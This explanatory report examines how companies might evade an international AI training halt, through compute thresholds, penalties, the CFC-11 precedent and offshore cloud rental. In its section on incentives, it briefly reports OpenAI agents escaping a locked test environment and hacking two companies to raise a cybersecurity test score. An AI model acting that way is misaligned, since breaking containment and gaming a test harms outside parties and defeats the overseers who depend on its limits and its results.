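# Corporate evasion of an AI halt within participating countries

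## What would an AI halt require of companies, and what counts as evading it?

An AI halt is an agreement between states that forbids training AI above a set scale, and often some AI research, until the states lift it. No such halt is in force as of December 2026. Private companies do much of the work that a participating state (a country that has joined a halt and means to enforce it) would have promised to stop. Corporate evasion is prohibited AI work that a company does even though its own government is complying with the halt. The company might rent computers abroad, work through a foreign subsidiary or a shell company (a legal entity with little or no business of its own), mislabel the work, or claim a research exemption for it. Nobody has yet seen how companies respond to a halt, so the evidence on these methods comes from draft agreements, technical studies, export controls on chips,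 and earlier bans on other things.

What counts as evasion depends on what the halt forbids. Most proposals define the prohibition by computing power because of how companies make AI models.

### How training uses compute

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. A single addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. This total is usually called "compute", a word also used for the computing power that supplies it.

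As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so the size of a run can be estimated in advance. Two of the six produce the output, and four work out the correction to the parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters on any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this rule. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers, takes only two FLOP per parameter for each token because there is no correction. The same chips can do both jobs, so if a halt lets existing AI services continue, the chips stay on and somebody has to establish what they are being used for.

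*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 and since revised, contains the full text of a possible halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants no one to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. They would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they would regulate compute because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone with the plans for a run can estimate its FLOP.

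Large runs also need thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which few companies make. Chip capacity is commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a processor from the American firm Nvidia. At a realistic working speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy roughly 1,000 H100s for a month. The largest runs of 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy some 160,000 of them for three months, and a company could not easily hide an installation of that size.

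Compute is a proxy for ability, though, and becomes a less accurate one over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves now. The draft addresses this by also restricting some AI research and letting officials lower the limits.

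### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft has one set of limits for training runs and another for groups of chips.

Companies may not start a new training run above 10^24 FLOP. This threshold is slightly below the compute used for good 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The paper lists gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The paper counts between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can still forbid companies to improve them substantially.

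A training run of 10^22 FLOP or more that stays under these ceilings needs permission. The participating state must report it beforehand to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, and include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, a company may train any model without reporting it.

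The definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not prompting, which changes only the instructions a user gives. A developer must count every operation in full, even after switching to a coarser number format that lets the chips perform more operations per second.

The limit on chips is 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger group is a "covered chip cluster" and may be kept only in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can visit. Chips form one cluster if they share a site, are joined by fast links (more than 25 gigabits per second between machines), or work on the same job over any network. Total memory counts as well as speed. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals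 but nearly every serious AI company.

These two sets of limits fit together, and simple arithmetic shows how. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format the draft uses as its standard. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. For the largest cluster that escapes registration:

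16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring above this size | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on larger training runs of any kind | 5 years |

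Scher and colleagues estimate that the smallest of these runs would take about one week, assuming the chips work at nearly full speed. All three times would halve in an 8-bit format, where an H100 is about twice as fast.

The chip limit therefore does much to prevent the largest training runs. A company with a single unregistered cluster would need years to break the main ban, and its model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Matching the largest runs of 2025 would take some 2,500 years. The limit gives much less protection against smaller runs, which would take eighteen days or half a year, and even half a year is feasible for a determined firm. For runs of those sizes, the draft has to rely on companies obeying the rule or on someone noticing when they don't. The draft calls its numbers best guesses that need further study, and the numbers for these smaller runs seem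 to need it most.

In rough outline, an AI company in a participating state would have to stop any run above the ceilings. It would have to move its larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement's start. It would also give its government the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in them for an international register, which the government would update at least every 90 days. Before transferring chips, it would have to notify the government early enough for the state to announce the transfer 14 days ahead, and then wait for approval. It could not freely discard chips, because a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. It could keep selling access to its existing models.

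### Milder rules than a halt

Many people propose slowing AI development rather than stopping it, an aim now called "pacing". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, by Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sorts the options by what they restrict. One option caps the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful), for example at 10%. Another requires official approval before each large training run. A third delays when a company may use a new model internally.

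These fall far short of a full halt. Under a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still put 10,000 of them on capabilities research. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Because the cap is a share of the company's chips, a company that doubles its stock also doubles its allowance.

What counts as evasion depends on the rule. The MIRI draft forbids any training run above the ceiling, wherever it happens, so showing that the run took place is most of the proof. Under a cap on research, the same run may be legal, and a company breaks the rule by describing research as something else, such as customer service or safety work. Under an approval rule, a company breaks the rule by starting a run without asking. A delay on internal use may be the hardest rule to police from outside, because the company trained and holds the model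 lawfully, and only the purpose of a particular job is prohibited. Lifland reduces the ways of cheating to two: misleading auditors about the computers they can see, and using computers hidden from them.

Lifland also gives a reason not to rely only on delaying training runs. Researchers would keep improving their software, creating a "software overhang" of unused improvements. Progress could jump once training was permitted, and the improvements could leak to others before then. The longer the delay lasted, the more progress a company might make with a single unauthorised run. This is one of the better arguments for restricting research as well as training, although it is much harder to define what research is off limits.

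### How a treaty reaches a company

An international agreement binds the states that join it, not the companies within them. In the MIRI draft, each party promises to do no forbidden training itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do any, which includes companies. In most countries, a prosecutor cannot charge a firm under the treaty alone. The legislature first has to pass a law that forbids the conduct, names a regulator and sets penalties.

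Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for industry. After the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Both show that governments can turn a treaty into duties for private firms, but that doing so takes time. The chemical weapons statute came in October 1998, about 18 months after ratification in April 1997. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for finding, listing and moving the chips. Unless legislatures acted before the agreement took effect, there would be a period in which countries had promised to stop companies but had no law requiring them to stop.

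Domestic law would also have to settle matters that the treaty leaves open. Moving privately owned chips into declared facilities interferes with property rights, and the authors suggest that the American government might have to use its power to take property for public purposes, which the Fifth Amendment allows only with fair compensation. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever its real aim. That presumption is convenient between states, but a criminal court would probably require proof of what the people in the company knew. The head of the technical agency may also change a threshold immediately if delay poses a security risk, and the change can last up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. A statute that fixed the threshold at 10^24 would become outdated, so the legislature would have to let a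 regulator adjust the figure.

Last, "jurisdiction" can mean only a country's territory, or it can also cover its citizens and companies abroad. A government that legislates only for its own territory may sincerely believe it has met its obligations while its companies train models in other countries.

### Breach, avoidance and state defection

Suppose a developer based in a participating state completes a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI ceiling. The resulting model should not exist, but who has done wrong and what anyone can do about it depend on how the run came about.

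If the government ordered or paid for the evasion, the state itself has broken the agreement through the company. This is state defection, the traditional concern of arms control. Domestic police are no use because they work for that government, so the remedies are diplomatic pressure, sanctions and whatever stronger measures the agreement permits.

The government may also have had no part in the run but preferred not to know about it. Its regulator may have received a warning and done nothing, or never been given the staff to inspect anything. Such a state can deny that it knew, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it was complicit or incompetent. The MIRI draft requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to halt it, if it is still going on, and report it to the technical agency. A state that does this has kept its promise even though a forbidden run took place on its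 territory, but one that discovers the run and stays silent is itself in breach.

In a third version, the law forbids the run, officials are trying to enforce it, and the company deceives them. This is a breach by the company, and ordinary law enforcement handles it through investigators, courts, fines and prison. The government supports the rule in this case and can use search powers that no international inspector has.

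The company may also have broken no law. The statute might cover data centres at home but not rented ones abroad, or developers but not their affiliates. Using such a gap is avoidance. Nobody can be prosecuted for it, so the remedy is to change the law.

Tax lawyers use "evasion" only for illegal conduct and call legal workarounds "avoidance". For a halt, it makes more sense to count both as corporate evasion if the work is of a kind the agreement was meant to stop, because the resulting model is equally powerful either way. The two still need different responses, and legislators can make avoidance illegal. The MIRI draft forbids states from breaking up or reassigning groups of chips to escape registration, and a national law could apply a similar clause to companies. Such a law would be vaguer, because a court would have to decide why a company arranged its chips as it did.

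A company based and training in a state that has not joined the halt (a non-party) is not evading the halt in this sense, because the rule does not apply to it. Cases are harder to judge when a company covered by the halt trains in a non-party state.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

No government has put a halt into law, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the leading AI company that develops the Claude models, has argued against one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He instead proposes slowing development through American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed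 inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced systems.

Two of the outline's proposals come closest to the duties a halt would impose. The government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Under the outline, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), federal law should be mainly a floor that states may exceed, and complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026).

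In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. They consider that useful but far too little. Their main disagreement with Amodei is over how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might manage it alone while still ahead of China. The forecasters believe it will take many years, longer than any national lead would last, and will therefore require an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Much of the case for a halt depends on how long safety work will take, which nobody can reliably estimate.

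*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act imposes the lightest requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July with uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the revised version without Obernolte's formal support, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before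 releasing an advanced model, but they would still have considerable freedom before release, including during training.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models when she announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues add that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so a regulator with that power could in principle cap research compute, perhaps near the MIRI ceilings, without a new statute. Of the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe in the three proposals, this one would do the most to carry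 out a halt domestically.

None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to improve when Democrats take over both chambers in January, though the White House may be unreceptive. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws make developers disclose more about their work but do not forbid training runs because of their size. The SAFE AI Act's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, more than four times as long as the MIRI draft gives a country to register its chips.

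## Would it pay a company to evade a halt?

Some companies would break a law against large training runs if they expected to profit. Whether they would profit depends on how much the forbidden model is worth to them and how much they could expect to lose by breaking the law.

### Why a company might carry on

The biggest gain from evading a halt is a lead over rivals who have stopped. AI companies usually catch up with one another within months, so a better model gives its developer only a brief advantage. Under a halt, the law would hold rivals back, and the advantage could last as long as the halt did. The gain is therefore largest when everyone else complies. But the lead would be hard to exploit, because selling access to a model far better than anything permitted would attract investigators. The company would have to use the model quietly, perhaps to speed up its own research or to be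 ready when the halt ended.

A halt could also reduce what companies earn from chips they have already bought. At 2025 prices, the 160,000 H100s for one of that year's largest runs would cost about $5 billion. If they last five years, they lose about $1 billion in value each year whether or not anyone uses them. The company cannot get the purchase money back either way, so its incentive to evade depends on how much more the chips would earn in training than in their best legal use. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep its chips busy serving existing models, so its loss from complying might be modest. The loss would be larger for a company that had borrowed to buy chips in the expectation of selling much better models.

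A company might also evade a halt because it fears that others are cheating. In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each player does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) used the term for the labs' position. If the term fits, a company would cheat even if it were sure its rivals were honest, and only penalties could stop it. But some people at the labs think a race could end in disaster for everyone. A company run by such people would prefer to stop as long as the others stopped too, and would carry on only if it suspected them of cheating. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections are more valuable in an assurance game because they reassure honest companies as well as catching dishonest ones. Companies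 probably differ in which game they think they are playing.

An executive may also believe that the company's work is safe and that the ban is mistaken in its case. Fines are less likely to deter someone who believes this, and the belief can be wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

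### Why it might stop

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop training when no law requires it, but pausing after an accident is very different from obeying a halt for years.

Only a handful of companies can train frontier AI models, and they would find it hard to do so in secret. Rahman (2026), a researcher at MIRI, points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data centres large enough for this training draw too much power and cover too much ground to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Rahman adds that authorities in market economies can easily detect private companies buying hardware on this scale. Governments could also station inspectors inside the labs and data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under those conditions to taking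 off from a runway without the control tower noticing.

This protection is weaker near the MIRI ceiling. A month-long run of that size would need about a thousand H100s, which would cost roughly $30 million. Far more companies could afford that than could match the largest developers' spending, and outsiders watch these companies much less closely than the largest developers.

A hidden run also needs skilled people, and many of them have asked for a way to slow AI down. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Amodei was among them. A few days later Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

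Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. That is weaker than asking for a slowdown now, and much weaker than asking for a halt. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that it expects the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and wants to work on the tools with other labs (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). People who want everyone to slow down together may still refuse to slow down alone, so the letter is better evidence that staff would support a halt than that their companies would obey one they believed others were breaking. Still, an executive planning a forbidden training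 run would have to recruit from this workforce or hide the run from it.

### How likely must detection be?

A simple model puts numbers on the choice. Suppose a company gains G if nobody detects its forbidden run and loses F if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the company can expect to gain:

(1 − p) × G − p × F

Evasion pays when this is more than zero, which is the case when:

p < G ÷ (G + F)

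Suppose the secret model is worth $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the penalty is $1 million, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is above 99.99%, which no inspectorate could promise. If the penalty is $20 billion, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, which a competent inspectorate might achieve.

The formula assumes that a company gets nothing from the model once the authorities catch it. If the company could pay the fine and keep the benefit, evasion would pay whenever p was below G ÷ F. The $20 billion penalty would then deter evasion only if the chance of detection were above 50%, and a penalty below $10 billion would not deter it even if detection were certain. Courts would therefore need the power to make a company delete the model, although its researchers would still know what they had learned from it.

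### What the law charges now

The penalties in related laws show what legislators and regulators are used to. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, the state's transparency law for the largest developers. Violations include failing to report an incident and departing from the developer's own safety framework. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

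Fines can be larger in the European Union, where Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

American export controls are the closest comparison in subject matter, because they cover AI chips and the machines that make them. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to China through Korea without a license. This was the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), and the legal maximum, at twice the $126 million value of the goods.

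| Penalty | Amount | Detection needed to deter a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 99.99% |
| SB 53 before the cut | $10 million | 99.9% |
| SB 1047, first violation, on a $1 billion run | $100 million | 99% |
| Applied Materials settlement | $252 million | 98% |
| EU AI Act, company with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 87% |
| Twice the gain | $20 billion | 33% |

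The export penalty was harsh relative to what Applied Materials stood to gain. It looks weak in the table because the sales were small next to $10 billion. If the company made a 30% profit on the goods and kept it, the fine would deter at any detection rate above 15%. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reported a milder fine of half the value of Bosch's sales to Huawei, which on the same assumptions would deter only at detection rates above 60%.

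Peters, the American official in charge of export enforcement, argued in February 2026 that even the maximum legal fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*). A bill in Congress would raise the maximum to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

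This formula would not work unchanged for a halt, because a company that trains a model for its own use sells nothing. The cost of the run would be easy to measure but may be a small fraction of what the model is worth. A share of turnover works better against large companies, but a new company might have almost no turnover. The most direct basis would be the model's value, but the company and the prosecutor would disagree about how much it is worth.

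### What the model leaves out

A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and its shareholders pay it, but the executives who decide to break the law can go to prison. Wilful export violations can bring sentences of up to 20 years, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The threat of prison probably deters executives more than any amount in the table, at least if they think a conviction is likely.

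Authorities can also take away what a company needs to operate. According to the law firm Fenwick, Applied Materials received a suspended three-year denial order, which the government can activate if the company breaks the settlement. A denial order cuts a company off from goods under American export control. An AI developer that lost its chips, or the right to buy or rent more, might lose its whole business. Customers, investors and staff might also leave.

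Other omissions make the model too optimistic. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a $20 billion fine on a start-up worth $2 billion is in effect a $2 billion fine, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 33% to 83%. The model also includes only the company's own gains and losses. If a forbidden model could greatly harm other people, a penalty just large enough to make evasion unprofitable on average could still leave the public at unacceptable risk.

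The model's most serious omission is that it makes no difference when the authorities detect a training run, whereas a halt is supposed to prevent the AI from existing at all. Even the largest runs of 2025 took only about three months, and export cases move slowly by comparison. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, over possible chip diversion in 2024. Officials inspected it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

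The length of the run therefore matters. Suppose the authorities have the same chance of finding a run in each month. A monthly chance of less than 2% is enough to give them a 33% chance of finding a two-year run before it ends, but for a three-month run they need about 13% a month. Rahman expects this to push evaders towards shorter runs, but shorter runs need more chips at once, which makes them easier to notice.

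### The CFC-11 case

The Montreal Protocol has tested whether private firms will defy a ban that their own state has accepted. Countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. This gas damages the ozone layer and was once used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. China had a record of full compliance, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

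In May 2018, American and European scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling about half as fast as before. They inferred that global emissions had been 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2013, give or take 5,000. A later review, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, puts the rise at about 15,000 tonnes a year, or 30%.

Researchers estimated where the CFC-11 came from by comparing measurements at monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, with simulations of how the wind carries gases. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Its emissions had more than doubled, and the increase made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, though nobody has located the source of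 the rest. The region was also emitting more of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggested new production there as well as use, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*.

Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11, a banned gas, because stricter building standards and the phase-out of a substitute chemical had pushed up the substitute's price, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Its investigators obtained evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces, and traders told them that most of China's foam industry was using CFC-11.

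China disputed the group's report but began inspections. Yang reports that between August and October 2018, officials visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of only ten. They also found two production sites, which accounted for 29.9 tonnes. The traders may have exaggerated, or companies may have cleaned up after the publicity. Either way, the air measurements indicated thousands of tonnes a year, so anyone relying on inspections alone would have badly underestimated the problem.

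A second campaign in 2019 led to China's first prison sentence for this kind of offence. A company in Zhejiang province had bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in under two years, and its legal representative knew about the ban, according to the court summary in InforMEA's *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*. The company forfeited more than 1.4 million yuan in profits and paid a fine of 700,000 yuan, and the representative went to prison for ten months (Hou, 2020, *Exec gets prison for banned chemical*). By the deterrence formula, the offence paid financially unless the company thought its chance of getting caught was at least 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.7), or 67%. China substantially raised the penalties in 2024.

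By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, according to Science News. Private firms had defied the ban for about five years before outsiders exposed them, and the violations largely ended within two years after that. The offenders were small foam makers and a few underground factories, where regulators were not looking, rather than the 50 or so large chemical producers, which worked under quotas and frequent inspections. Under an AI halt, evasion might likewise come from companies with a thousand chips rather than from the famous laboratories.

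### Whether AI training leaves a similar trace

CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, so scientists could measure it from other countries without China's permission. Because new production is banned, a large unexplained rise pointed to a breach. AI training gives off nothing so distinctive. A large data centre produces heat and uses a lot of electricity whatever its chips are computing.

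Carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, is a closer comparison. Countries had to end most uses of it by 2010, but factories may still use it as an ingredient in other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year. Because some uses remain legal, that figure does not by itself prove that anyone broke the rules, and investigators have to find out which factories released the gas and why. Similarly, if a satellite image showed a busy data centre, investigators would still have to find out who was using it and for what.

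Carbon tetrachloride is also used to make CFC-11, and after the scandal China started its new monitoring network by tracking that chemical. The equivalent for AI would be tracking chips. A register could show that a company had 5,000 more chips than it had declared, but finding out what the declared chips were computing would require access to the machines.

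## Could a company keep training on rented computers abroad?

A company can train a model on computers that it rents from a cloud provider and uses over the internet. The compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips differ from missiles in this respect, because a user can "dial in remotely". A company whose country had joined a halt might therefore keep its staff at home and run the forbidden training in another country.

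### How remote rental works

The provider houses, powers and cools the chips. The customer logs in from its own office, copies its code and training data to the provider's machines, starts the run and monitors it. When the run ends, the customer downloads the finished parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes in an 8-bit format. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer them in about an hour and a half. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

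Renting also costs far less than buying. A thousand H100s running for a month are enough for a training run at the MIRI ceiling. Renting them for that month would cost less than $2 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, a common price in 2025, while buying them would cost roughly $30 million.

Renting computers abroad can put the chips, the customer and the provider under different laws. Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Malaysia, on chips owned by a Singaporean provider. American law applies to the company and its staff, Malaysian law to the building, and Singaporean law to the provider. American export law may also apply to the chips. Officials in California might find only a payment to a cloud provider, while officials in Malaysia might see only a busy data centre. The provider knows more than either, but may not know what the chips are computing. Tan's analysis for the Carnegie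 Endowment for International Peace, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), reports that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

### Whether the host country has joined

A company gains little by renting chips in another participating state. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would be in a declared facility, and the host government would have to stop a forbidden run regardless of who ordered it. The two governments would still have to share evidence quickly, because the machines would be in one country and the people who gave the orders, and their emails, in another. Both governments, though, have promised to enforce the same rule. A company might still look for the participating state with the fewest inspectors.

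In a country that has not joined the halt, the provider breaks no local law by hosting the run, and local officials have no duty to look for it. The company's home government can still forbid its companies and citizens to conduct such runs abroad, much as American law forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. To enforce that ban, it would have to prove what happened in a data centre that its investigators cannot enter.

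A participating state may also have power over the chips themselves, if its companies designed or made them. The United States has used this power against China, and most of the evidence on offshore rental comes from that dispute.

### Chinese companies in South-East Asia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2025, the press reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese provider. Tan, who collects these cases, also reports that Chinese customers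 have reserved much of South-East Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

None of this was secret or, on the usual reading of the law, illegal. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued an opinion that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence.

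Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, a requirement that BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore own the chips only if the exporter had a licence, but it could rent identical ones from a Malaysian company.

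American officials took more interest in remote access after July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a review that the enforcement arm of BIS began a few days later. Officials set out to list the countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and, separately, the countries where Chinese firms use such chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was not an offence.

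Kimi K3 is weaker evidence about rental than this sequence suggests, because a strong model shows that its developer had access to a lot of compute, but not whether the developer smuggled the chips, rented them or bought them legally. Under a halt, investigators of a suspicious model would face the same uncertainty, although the training run itself would be the offence.

### Two gaps in American law

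According to Tan, a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in a third country or in one inside the United States. There is solid evidence for the first and much less for the second. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

The government has more power over the remote use of chips that go abroad than of chips that stay in the United States. When chips are exported, BIS can attach conditions to the licence, including conditions on who may use them remotely. It had rarely used this power, but did so in a January 2026 rule that allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The rule's terms, quoted in the Federal Register, require the final recipient to check its customers' identities to keep out unauthorised remote users. When an American company, or the American subsidiary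 of a foreign one, buys chips for a data centre in the United States, there is no export, so BIS has few tools even if the people using the chips are in Shanghai.

Congress has tried to close both gaps. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the legal definition of an export to cover remote access, so BIS could require cloud providers to check their customers and punish those that did not. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but was still not law in early December 2026. Tan argues for closing both gaps together, because a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead.

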